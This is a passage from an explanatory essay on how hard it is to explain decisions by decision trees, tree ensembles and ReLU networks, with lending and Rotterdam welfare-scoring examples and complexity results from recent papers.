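Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two tools, ITI and Interpretable AI. The second is a commercial product designed to produce readable trees, and they limited it to six levels of tests. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's tested at least one variable that the output did not depend on. The share varied a lot by dataset. In Interpretable AI's trees, it was 86% for rating cars and zero for recognising handwritten digits. The researchers also examined example decision trees from textbooks and papers, and all 24 in their list had at least one path with a redundant variable.

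They found more redundancy in some trees that other researchers had optimised to be both accurate and small. In four published trees from the tools OSDT and GOSDT, including the two above, between 55% and 75% of paths included an unnecessary test. Each tree has only five to nine paths, so 60% can mean three paths out of five. Still, optimising a tree to be small does not remove all redundancy from its paths.

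In larger trees the excess can be much greater. One path in a tree that ITI learned from thyroid data had 40 tests, although five or six variables were enough. Izza and colleagues describe cases like this as having more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones. Although a reader would still have to get through all 40 tests, that ratio overstates the number of irrelevant facts. It compares tests with variables, and ITI often tests one variable several times at different thresholds.

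Removing the redundancy was fast, averaging 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees, compared with 70 seconds for training. So the paper is less damaging to decision trees than it may sound. It shows that people should not treat the raw path as the reason for a decision, but also that a computer can quickly remove the path's redundant parts.

### A short reason is easy, the shortest is not

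The quick method starts with all of a person's values and tries to drop them one at a time. After each drop, the computer walks through the tree again, following every branch wherever a test uses a dropped variable. If every leaf it reaches has the original output, the remaining values are sufficient and the value stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) both give versions of this procedure. It always ends with a minimal reason, and the work grows roughly with the size of the tree multiplied by the number of variables. The method is quick because sufficiency is easy to check on a tree, whereas that check alone is already hard for neural networks.

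The quick method can miss the minimum reason. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a small tree that recognises Cattleya orchids from four yes-or-no features. Suppose a plant has all four: fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and a sympodial growth habit. Fragrance and growth habit are enough to identify it. But if the computer drops fragrance first, it can't drop any of the others, so it stops with three features instead of two.

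Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many individual examples may still be easy.

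The difficulty comes from the lists in the noughts-and-crosses example. Every leaf with the opposite output gives a list of facts that keep the person from reaching it, and a reason must contain at least one fact from each list. The best choice is easy to see with three lists, but harder to find with thousands that overlap. A fact that appears in many lists may still be a bad choice, because the facts needed for the remaining lists may already include one from every list it appears in. Computer scientists call this the hitting set problem, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, show that a decision tree can encode any instance of it.

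Finding a reason that is nearly the smallest is also hard. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) summarises the known results for hitting sets. Unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can always find a set within a fixed multiple of the smallest one. The best multiple a fast method can guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of lists. Trees can encode hitting-set problems, so the same limit applies to finding small reasons for a tree's decisions.

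Allowing a few exceptions does not help either. We could, for instance, accept a reason that fixes the output for 95% of the possible values of the other inputs, but Arenas and colleagues prove that even a minimal reason is hard to find under this looser standard. Dropping values one at a time no longer works, because fixing an extra value can make the output less certain. They give a three-variable tree in which removing any single value breaks the standard, but removing all three does not.

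Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation under the looser standard, given a slightly stronger assumption about what computers cannot do quickly. For example, one tree with 10,000 inputs might need only ten facts to fix the output for 75% of the possible values of the rest, while another might need at least 9,990 to fix it for even 25%. No such method can reliably tell cases like these apart.

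Minimum reasons have been much easier to find in real trees than the worst case suggests. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets with CART and used a constraint solver to look for minimum reasons. They listed every minimum reason for all the inputs they sampled in 87 of the datasets, and the median time was above one second in only two. The quick method's reasons had the same median length as the minimum ones in eleven of the twelve datasets for which they print results. For one person and one tree, then, NP-hardness mostly means that nobody can guarantee a fast search.

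### Two correct answers to the same question

The number of reasons is a more practical problem. Audemard and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even if every path is short. With 63 yes-or-no inputs and only six tests on each path, the decision about one person can have more than 400,000 minimal reasons. In their experiments, the decision about one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664. They display two that differ in many of their pixels. Restricting the search to minimum reasons helps, but there can be exponentially many of those too.

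Two sufficient reasons for the same output can have no facts in common. Suppose X holds all four corners in the noughts-and-crosses game, but not the centre. The computer tests the centre, the top-left corner and the bottom-left corner, and outputs "X won". The two left-hand corners are a minimum sufficient reason, and so are the two right-hand corners, which the computer did not test in this run. Two auditors could therefore both explain the output correctly while citing entirely different facts. *ExplAIner* (2026) describes a family of trees in which one input has exactly two sufficient reasons that share no variable, and either can be as long as we like.

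Which reason a lender gives for refusing a loan could matter a great deal. Carla's four missed payments were enough to refuse her, and so were her income and debts. A lender who mentions only the missed payments would be telling the truth, but she may spend a year paying every bill on time and then find that her debts still rule her out. The lender could also pick whichever reason is least likely to lead to a complaint.

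Izza and colleagues would narrow the choice by allowing only facts that the tree tested on the person's path. They consider the right-hand corners a poor explanation because many boards that reach the same leaf have no X there, whereas the left-hand corners apply to all of them. The rule is sensible for anyone who wants an explanation to cover more than one case, and it also keeps the explanation closer to what happened in the run.

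But the path depends partly on arbitrary choices in how the tree is laid out. McTavish and colleagues note that a rule requiring two conditions can become a tree that tests either one first. If a lender approves only people with few missed payments and low debts, one tree would refuse Carla at its first test because of her missed payments, and the other because of her debts. Both trees make the same decision about every possible applicant. Such equivalent trees are common in practice. For the COMPAS data on rearrests, the researchers found an average of about 12,785 trees that were nearly as good as the best one, but only about 2,135 of them differed in any prediction.

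They therefore rewrite a tree as a compact list of sufficient conditions that does not depend on the order of the tests. The eight leaves of the noughts-and-crosses tree reduce to the rule that X has won if it holds the centre or any two neighbouring corners, which is far easier to understand than any of the paths. However, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that the rewriting can take exponential time and memory for some trees. They give fast methods for checking whether two trees are equivalent and for removing redundant facts, but these do not summarise the whole tree.

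An auditor who cannot list every reason can still quickly find which facts appear in all of them. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give the example of a tree that recommends films. For a 90-minute film from 2005 with a high rating, the length and the rating are a sufficient reason, and so are the length and the year. The length is in both, so no correct explanation can leave it out. Some decisions have no such fact, as with the four corners.

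A tree can also give a complete list of the smallest sets of changes that would have altered the output. Each set comes from a leaf with a different output, so there cannot be more sets than leaves, and Audemard and colleagues show that a computer can list them all quickly. Carla would learn that she needs both fewer missed payments and lower debts, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for credit profiles. But the full list can be too long to send to anyone. In trees trained on census data about incomes, the median person had 201 such sets, so somebody would have to decide which ones to mention.

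## A forest of trees: hundreds of paths for one person

A single tree can learn coincidences in its training data, such as a few late payers who all happened to rent. Tree ensembles reduce this problem by combining the outputs of many trees, and people use them in lending, medicine and criminal justice. Each path is as easy to follow as the path through a single tree, but one person has hundreds of paths, and the result depends on all of them together.

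### How the trees combine

To build a random forest, the computer draws a random sample of the past loans and grows a tree on it, considering only a random selection of the inputs at each test. It repeats this perhaps 500 times. A new applicant goes through all 500 trees, each tree's output counts as one vote, and the majority decides the outcome. Because the trees differ, they tend to make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the vote.

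Boosted trees are built in sequence. The first tree tries to predict the outcome, the second tries to correct the first tree's errors, the third corrects what the first two still get wrong, and so on, as *ShapShift* (2026) describes. Each leaf holds a number, and the applicant's score is the sum of the numbers on the leaves they reach. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) covers both kinds of ensemble with one formula:

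$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, T_i(x).$$

Here *T*ᵢ(*x*) is the value on the leaf that applicant *x* reaches in tree *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that tree's weight. In a random forest all the weights are equal and each value is a vote. In boosted trees the values can be negative, and the lender might approve anyone whose total is above zero.

The randomness ends with training, so anyone who has the finished ensemble and knows how it combines the trees' outputs can replay a decision. A vote of 500 trees can end 250 to 250, so there must be a rule for ties. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, mention that scikit-learn, a popular software library, uses the trees' probability estimates instead of counting votes. The same 500 trees could therefore approve a borderline applicant under one rule and refuse them under another.

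### 2,500 comparisons for one applicant

Suppose a lender's forest has 500 trees, each with five levels of tests and 32 leaves. The forest then has 15,500 tests and 16,000 leaves. An applicant goes through five tests in each tree, or 2,500 altogether, and ends at one leaf per tree. A computer can list all 500 paths in milliseconds.

Picking one leaf from every tree gives 32^500 combinations, a number with 753 digits. Most are impossible because the trees test the same inputs. Nobody can reach a leaf for incomes above €3,000 in one tree and a leaf for incomes below €2,000 in another.

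To count what remains, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, cut the range of each input at every threshold the trees use. The cuts divide all possible applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same answer to every test. If the trees use *h*ⱼ different thresholds for input *j*, and there are *p* inputs, the number of boxes is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} (h_j + 1).$$

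If the lender collects 20 items of data, there can be at most 776^20 boxes, even if no two of the 15,500 tests share a threshold. That 58-digit number is far smaller than 32^500, but there are still far more boxes than people, so two applicants will probably not share all 500 leaves.

They can even get the same result without sharing any. Izza and Marques-Silva use a small forest that predicts heart disease:

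```
tree 1:  if arteries blocked:   yes if chest pain, otherwise no
         else:                  no
tree 2:  if circulation good:   no
         else:                  yes if weight > 75, otherwise no
tree 3:  if circulation good:   yes if arteries blocked, otherwise no
         else:                  yes if chest pain, otherwise no
```

For a patient with chest pain, blocked arteries and good circulation, trees 1 and 3 output "yes", so the forest predicts heart disease by two votes to one. For another patient, who has chest pain, clear arteries and poor circulation and weighs 80 kilos, trees 2 and 3 output "yes", and the vote is again two to one. The two patients reach different leaves in all three trees. In the lender's forest, two applicants might each be approved by 300 trees but share only 100 of them, and they could reach different leaves even in those 100.

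From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this size to flag welfare recipients for fraud investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, it consisted of 500 boosted trees with up to nine questions each and drew on 315 inputs. The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the model and related material. An online project, *rotterdam risk scores*, then let visitors run the model and see a person's route through every tree.

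The project can also print the route as text. One example is a single sentence with more than 150 conditions, each starting with "Because", that ends with a risk score of 0.6661. The conditions include the person's age, the number of days at their current address and the number of emails they received. Someone could check each condition against their file, but they could not tell which ones had raised the score and which had lowered it. In one individual tree, a hypothetical person who became a parent before the age of 17.5, had lived at their address for less than 4,550 days and met some further conditions received 0.0066. That number means little on its own because a boosted tree corrects the trees before it.

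Even all 500 paths would not explain why the city investigated someone, because that also depended on everyone else's scores. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred the top 10%.

### Which facts settled the vote

A sufficient reason would be much shorter than 500 paths. Izza and Marques-Silva look for one for a patient who has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and who weighs 70 kilos. Trees 1 and 3 output "yes" and tree 2 outputs "no", so the forest outputs "yes" by majority. Blocked arteries and chest pain are enough to guarantee this result. Together they guarantee a "yes" from tree 1. They also guarantee one from tree 3, which outputs "yes" because of the blocked arteries if circulation is good and because of the chest pain if it is poor. Copying out the paths through the two winning trees would also have included poor circulation, although it made no difference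 to the result.

Finding such a reason is much harder with 500 trees. In one tree, a single reachable leaf with the opposite output disproves a proposed reason. In a forest, most of the trees may have such leaves and the reason may still hold. For example, one tree might refuse only people with incomes below €2,000 and another only people with incomes above €6,000, so the two could never refuse the same person. The computer therefore has to find out whether any single applicant could reach enough refusing leaves at once, and there may be far too many combinations to try.

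Izza and Marques-Silva prove that this can be hard even if every tree is tiny. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of three sets of conditions. We can turn this rule into a forest by giving each set its own tree, which outputs "yes" only if all the conditions in the set hold. We then add two trees that always output "yes". Someone who meets one set gets at least three of the five votes, and someone who meets none gets two. The same construction works for a thousand sets and 999 extra trees. Explaining an approval means working out whether a few facts guarantee that at least one of the thousand sets is met. This is a classic hard problem, and it remains hard even if each set has only three conditions.

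### One tree against an ensemble

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to explain one tree and an ensemble of trees. In the table, "fast" has the same technical meaning as for single trees.

| Task | One tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether given facts fix the output | Fast | coNP-complete: one exception disproves the claim, but no known fast method can always rule out exceptions |
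| Find the fewest inputs whose change could flip the output | Fast | NP-complete: a proposed change is quick to check, but no known fast method always finds the smallest |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete: the search is thought to remain hard even with instant answers about whether each candidate is sufficient |
| Count how many ways of filling in the other inputs keep the output | Fast | #P-complete: as hard as counting every solution to a problem whose solutions are quick to check |
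| Calculate an input's Shapley value, a measure of its contribution | Fast | #P-hard: at least as hard as that kind of counting |

The first task is also coNP-complete for neural networks, so by this measure a forest of readable trees can be as hard to explain as a neural network.

Using smaller trees does not, in general, avoid the problem. Bassan and colleagues prove that every task for ensembles in the table remains hard even if the size of the trees is capped at a constant. Using fewer trees does help. With two trees of 32 leaves each, a computer can go through all 1,024 pairs of leaves, discard the impossible ones and examine the rest. Five such trees have about 34 million combinations, which is still manageable, but ten have more than a thousand trillion. For any fixed number of trees, all the tasks except finding a minimum sufficient reason become fast in the technical sense.

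Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. But five trees with 1,000 leaves each also have a thousand trillion combinations, so a "fast" computation can still be slow in practice. Fewer trees may make the model less accurate, too. Izza and Marques-Silva tried between 30 and 200 trees and settled on 100 because that gave the best accuracy.

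### Asking a solver

The table describes worst cases, and real forests have turned out to be much easier. Izza and Marques-Silva translate a forest into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The solver searches for a possible person who shares the proposed facts but gets a different output. If no such person can exist, the facts are a sufficient reason. Their method then drops one fact at a time and repeats the search, much like the quick method for a single tree.

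The tests covered 32 public datasets, using forests of 100 trees, each three to eight levels deep. On a laptop, an explanation took less than a second on average in all but three datasets. In one dataset with 64 inputs and ten possible outputs, the average was 2.8 seconds and the slowest explanation took 14.6. In 96% of cases, the solver was faster than Anchor, a popular method that gives no guarantee. So the solver can often find one exact, minimal reason almost immediately, although it may not be the shortest.

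Similar methods exist for boosted trees. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee covers only the predicted class. The facts given as a reason may ensure that the model labels someone high-risk, but the score could still vary a lot within that label. In Rotterdam the score determined a person's place in the ranking, so a reason of this kind would not have fully explained that place.

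Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, try another kind of solver. In answer-set programming, the user writes the rules that a valid explanation must satisfy, and the solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. The tests used 20 datasets and forests of 100 trees with up to six levels, with a limit of 100 seconds per decision. The new program found a sufficient reason for 57.7% of the decisions, while PyXAI, an existing tool based on SAT, always found one. The new program always found a set of changes that would flip the output, while PyXAI found one for 60.8% of decisions. The new program listed all such sets for 6.4% of decisions, and PyXAI did so for 42.6%.

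Both tools can also avoid searching through combinations of leaves. For an approval by boosted trees, they add up the lowest value each tree could still give if the proposed facts stay fixed. If the total is above zero, those facts guarantee the approval. This test is overcautious because it may combine leaves that no single person could reach together, so the explanation may include unnecessary facts. PyXAI always produced such an explanation in time, but the answer-set program did so for only 20.8% of decisions.

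The equivalent for a random forest is a set of facts that fixes the vote of each tree in a majority. A single decision can have a great many of these explanations. Takemura and colleagues could list all of them for some decisions about Titanic passengers, and found about 128,000 per decision, with an average of 213 conditions each. All of these explanations are correct, but few people would read one that long.

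### Merging the forest

An engineer can convert the whole forest into a model that is easier to explain, instead of searching again for each person. Vidal and colleagues merge a forest into one tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Their method starts from the boxes between thresholds and builds the smallest tree for each larger region from the smallest trees for its parts. The quick method for single trees can then find a minimal reason for anyone's decision.

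"Born-Again Tree Ensembles" describes merging forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, into single trees for six datasets. On the COMPAS data, the forests had about 47 leaves in total and the smallest merged trees had 37, which took a tenth of a second to find. On breast cancer data, the forests had 61 leaves, the smallest merged trees had 890, and the search took 23 minutes. Across all six datasets, the shallowest merged trees had an average depth of 9.3 tests, whereas going through ten separate trees can take 30. A larger forest might not merge into a readable tree. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and in the worst case the merged tree is as deep as all the original trees combined, which would be 2,500 tests for the lender's forest.

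Many branches of the merged trees were for people who did not appear in the training data, and some were for people who could not exist, such as pregnant men. In the shallowest trees, removing those branches cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33 and lowered accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the smaller tree no longer matches the forest exactly, so an applicant with an unusual combination of data might get a different answer from it than from the forest that decided their case. That applicant would be the person most in need of a correct explanation.

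In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) turn forests into logical circuits. A sorting network puts the trees' "yes" votes ahead of their "no" votes, so the middle value shows whether "yes" has a majority. Building such a circuit took at most 7.1 seconds for forests of up to 100 trees with four levels, and at most 324 seconds for 1,000 trees.

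Finding reasons in these circuits is hard, so Ji and Darwiche converted the circuits into a second form that makes it easier. The conversion was much slower, taking between half a second and 53 minutes on average for each possible output, depending on the dataset. They could handle at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets, but for one they used only nine. After the conversion, they could list every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, which took less than a second on average for 15 datasets. Decisions had fewer than seven such reasons on average in 13 datasets, but 761 in one.

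They also found that the decisions were fragile. In every dataset, flipping the output took fewer than two input changes on average. That may help someone in Ben's position, who wants to know what to change, but it also means that one mistake in a person's file can decide the case.

### Shapley values in place of a path

Many people who want to explain an ensemble use Shapley values, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. Imagine that we know nothing about an applicant and start with the average output for everyone. We then learn the applicant's data one item at a time, and each item moves the expected output up or down. The size of the move depends on what we already know, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For input *i* out of *n*, this gives

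$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs and *v*(*S*) is the expected output if we know only the inputs in *S*.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with too many missed payments or too much debt. Each problem affects half of all applicants, independently of the other, so the lender refuses 75%. Carla has both problems. If we learn about her missed payments first, the chance of refusal rises from 75% to 100%, and her debt adds nothing. If we learn about her debt first, it accounts for the whole increase. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each problem gets 12.5 percentage points.

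Now suppose another lender refuses only people who have both problems, which is 25% of applicants. Learning about one of Carla's problems raises the chance of refusal from 25% to 50%, and learning about the other raises it to 100%. Each problem now has a Shapley value of 37.5 points. Both lenders could truthfully tell Carla that her missed payments and her debt each account for half of the result. But she has to solve both problems to satisfy the first lender, and only one to satisfy the second.

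So Shapley values do not show whether a fact is enough by itself or matters only in combination with others. They also leave out the thresholds and the path. People commonly calculate them by assuming that the inputs are independent, which means averaging over some very unlikely applicants, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for fifteen years. Shapley values are popular partly because they can be fast to compute. A boosted model's raw score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so a computer can calculate the Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up. The hardness result in the table applies to the final yes or no, which is decided by a vote or a cut-off after the sum.

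Running the model again is enough for some purposes. To see whether gender affected the Rotterdam scores, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. This gives an exact answer for one input, but changing inputs one at a time can miss combinations. The first lender would still refuse Carla if only her missed payments or only her debt changed, so neither test would reveal why it refused her.

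Explaining a model in general can also be easier than explaining what it did with one person. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) looks for a set of inputs that is usually enough to predict the model's output, averaged over everyone in a fixed dataset. A fast method can always find a minimal set of this kind, even for tree ensembles and neural networks, because adding an input never makes the average prediction worse. For one person, an extra input can make the prediction worse, which is why reasons that allow a few exceptions are hard to find even in a single tree. An auditor could therefore quickly learn which inputs the lender's forest generally relies on, but Ben's refusal might depend on others.

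## A neural network rewritten as a decision tree

A forest spreads each decision over hundreds of trees, but many neural networks are equivalent to a single tree that produces exactly the same output for every input. The tree also gives a complete decision path for each person. However, that path includes a test for every neuron, and the tests are very different from those in an ordinary tree.

The equivalence holds for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the kind of neuron that compared Ben's repayments with 30% of his income. If a ReLU's weighted sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs that sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A person's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on or off for that person.

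### Three neurons and two applicants

Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, monthly income and monthly repayments, and three neurons:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,\ \text{repayments} - 0.3 \times \text{income})\\
h_2 &= \max(0,\ \text{income} - \text{repayments} - 1500)\\
h_3 &= \max(0,\ 0.5 \times \text{income} + \text{repayments} - 1200)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score is *h*₂ − 4*h*₁ − 0.5*h*₃, and the lender approves anyone with a score above zero. The first neuron responds to heavy debts and the second to money left over after repayments. The third adds half the income to the debts. No loan officer would ask for that sum, but nothing in training prevents a neuron from computing it.

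| | Ana (income 3,000, repayments 600) | Ben (income 2,000, repayments 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 600 − 900 = −300, off | 700 − 600 = 100, on |
| Neuron 2 | 3,000 − 600 − 1,500 = 900, on | 2,000 − 700 − 1,500 = −200, off |
| Neuron 3 | 1,500 + 600 − 1,200 = 900, on | 1,000 + 700 − 1,200 = 500, on |
| Score | 900 − 450 = 450, approved | −400 − 250 = −650, refused |

Ana's activation pattern is off, on, on, and Ben's is on, off, on. Once we know the pattern, we no longer need the "max", because an off neuron contributes zero and an on neuron contributes its weighted sum. Ana's score is therefore

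$$(\text{income} - \text{repayments} - 1500) - 0.5\,(0.5 \times \text{income} + \text{repayments} - 1200),$$

which simplifies to 0.75 × income − 1.5 × repayments − 900. The same steps for Ben give 0.95 × income − 4.5 × repayments + 600. Putting in their figures gives 450 and −650 again. Neither formula is an approximation. Each gives the network's exact score for everyone with the same pattern.

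### Eight leaves, one of them empty

Writing out the formula for every pattern turns the network into a tree:

```
if repayments > 0.3*income:
    if income - repayments > 1500:
        if 0.5*income + repayments > 1200:  score = 1.95*income - 5.5*repayments - 900
        else:                               (nobody can get here)
    else:
        if 0.5*income + repayments > 1200:  score = 0.95*income - 4.5*repayments + 600   <- Ben
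        else:                               score = 1.2*income - 4*repayments
else:
    if income - repayments > 1500:
        if 0.5*income + repayments > 1200:  score = 0.75*income - 1.5*repayments - 900   <- Ana
        else:                               score = income - repayments - 1500
    else:
        if 0.5*income + repayments > 1200:  score = 600 - 0.25*income - 0.5*repayments
        else:                               score = 0
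```

One leaf is empty because the first two neurons are both on only for people who earn more than about €2,143 and repay more than about €643, and the third neuron is always on for those people too.

Villani and McBurney (2023) prove in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree. For a network with *N* neurons, the tree has *N* levels and up to 2^*N* leaves.

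In the example, each level has the same test on every branch. In a network with several layers, tests after the first layer differ between branches, because a neuron in the second layer receives *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, which stand for different formulas on different branches. The lender's cut-off already varies in this way. On Ana's branch, a score above zero means that 0.75 × income is more than 1.5 × repayments + 900. On Ben's, it means that 0.95 × income + 600 is more than 4.5 × repayments.

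We can also draw the tree as a map, with income on one axis and repayments on the other. The first-layer tests are straight lines that divide the map into regions, each with its own linear formula. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, describe how every further layer then cuts each existing region into smaller ones, using different lines in each. For a network with two layers of neurons, the formula in one region is

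$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\bigl(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\bigr) + b_3,$$

where the *W*s contain the weights, the *b*s contain the constants, and each *D* records part of the activation pattern, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying everything out leaves one weight per input and one constant, however many layers there are.

Different patterns sometimes lead to the same formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives the example of a network with two inputs and six neurons. Only seven of its 64 conceivable patterns occur, and they produce three different formulas.

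An ordinary tree might test whether income is above 30,000, which anyone can check against a payslip. Each test in the network's tree can involve every input. With two inputs, we can still make sense of most of the tests, but with 400, each test would involve a weighted sum of up to 400 terms. The paths can also be much longer, since each has a test for every neuron.

### Almost every weight is in the slice

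A dynamic slice shortened the record of the ten-line loan program, but Ben's slice of the three-neuron network keeps eight of its nine weights. Six of the nine lead into the neurons and three lead out. Working backwards from Ben's score, we have to keep the weights leading into the first and third neurons, which supplied values, and those leading into the second, because they determined that it was off. We can drop only the weight on the second neuron's output, because it multiplied a zero.

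Larger networks have the same problem. In a dense network, each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so almost every weight with a nonzero input belongs to the slice. Two 1,000-neuron layers have a million weights between them. If half of the first layer outputs zero, about 500,000 of those weights remain in the slice.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by keeping only the larger contributions. Their tool, NNSlicer, runs all the training data through the network and records each neuron's average output. It then runs one image, measures how far each neuron departs from its average, and works backwards from the output. At each neuron it ranks the incoming contributions by size and discards the smallest, as long as their combined influence stays below a chosen threshold. Slicing for one image took about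 4 seconds on a network with 43,000 parameters and more than nine minutes on one with 11 million.

This is not a slice in the original sense, because the discarded parts did affect the output, and a different threshold would give a different slice. Such slices were still useful for detecting images altered to fool the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to guess the network's answer from the slice alone, and treated a mismatch as a sign of tampering. Across 17 kinds of attack, this method caught every altered image, and on average 83% of the images it flagged were altered. The slices evidently contained information about how the network had reached its answers, but the second model used that information without anyone having to read a slice.

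### Building only the branches that the data use

A complete tree quickly becomes too big to store as neurons are added. Twelve neurons allow 4,096 leaves, and 96 neurons allow about 8 × 10^28. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, which avoids building most of these leaves. It runs every example in a dataset through the network, notes which activation patterns occur, and builds branches only for those.

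They compared RENTT with ECDT, an exact conversion method from 2020, on three public datasets: measurements of 150 iris flowers, medical data on 768 people for predicting diabetes, and ratings of 1,728 cars. They trained ten networks of each size and tested each one five times with different samples of the data. ECDT could not convert the larger networks within the computer's 96 gigabytes of memory.

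RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and ECDT's as the number of neurons to the power of 19. Doubling the number of neurons therefore made RENTT two to three times slower and ECDT about 500,000 times slower. Nobody ran either method on a network of 10,000 neurons, but extending the curves fitted to smaller networks gives a running time of 3 to 30 minutes for RENTT and about 6 × 10^49 years for ECDT. The ECDT estimate means little more than that the method would never finish in practice. At that size, RENTT would also need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory, possibly more than the test computer had.

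RENTT's tree gives the same outputs as the network on the examples used to build the tree, apart from tiny rounding differences. A network with 12 neurons and its tree of 398 nodes (tests and leaves) both rated 94% of the cars correctly.

But a new person may have a pattern that nobody in the dataset had, so the tree has no branch for them. Software can add the branch, but it needs the original network's weights to do so. The lender therefore has to keep the network, which could have supplied the person's formula without a tree. Monke and colleagues mention leaving out only the branches that nobody could reach. That would make the tree exact for everyone, but it would take much more time and memory.

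A missing branch can be a useful warning. RENTT records how many examples reached each leaf, so a lender could see that only two past borrowers, or none, fell under the same formula as an applicant. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks used a single linear formula for all the data, which suggests a much simpler model would have been enough.

The trees can still be enormous. One network with 96 neurons used 54 inputs to predict the type of forest on a plot of land. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, or about 13 for each of the 581,012 plots in the data. A path through all 96 neurons has 96 tests with up to 54 weights each, so retracing the decision for one plot can involve more than 5,000 weights.

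Researchers disagree about whether such a tree makes a network understandable. Villani and McBurney write that computing the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand without further simplification. Their view seems right except for the smallest networks, because the conversion reorganises the weights without giving any of the weighted sums a meaning.

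### How many branches there could be

The small network had seven usable leaves out of eight, so 2^*N* is only an upper limit on the number of regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard for a network with one layer of neurons between its inputs and its output, as are several of the counting tasks for forests. With two such layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one linear formula is NP-hard.

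Their proof for two layers turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether any combination of yes-or-no values meets a list of conditions, such as "A or B". For that condition, the network gets the neuron

$$\max(0,\ 1 - A - B),$$

which outputs 1 if A and B are both 0, and outputs 0 if either is 1. The sum of these neurons is zero only if every condition holds. Fractions could cheat, since setting A and B to one half also satisfies this neuron, so further neurons subtract a penalty for any value that is not close to 0 or 1. The finished network outputs zero everywhere except in a small area around each solution. If the puzzle has no solution, a single formula, "output zero", covers every input.

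A lender's network could in principle behave the same way and refuse every applicant except those whose data fall within one tiny range. No known fast method can always determine whether such a range exists. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even approximating the number of formulas is hard for networks with two or more layers of neurons.

Typical networks are much simpler than these worst cases. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. They proved that the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they considered the whole space of inputs. For a single layer of *N* neurons and *n* inputs, the number of regions is normally

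$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i},$$

which gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for the lender's network. If there are many more neurons than inputs, this is roughly *N*^*n*/*n*!. Hanin and Rolnick argue that networks with more layers have about the same number on average, although their maximum is much higher.

They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional cross-sections of the input space. For a network of *N* neurons, the count started near *N*²/2 and changed little during training. With 60 neurons, that would be about 1,800 regions, compared with more than 10^18 conceivable on/off patterns. Creating many more regions would require neurons to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, and training rarely seems to produce weights that cause this. These results may not carry over to larger models. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022)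 notes that existing experiments had covered only small networks.

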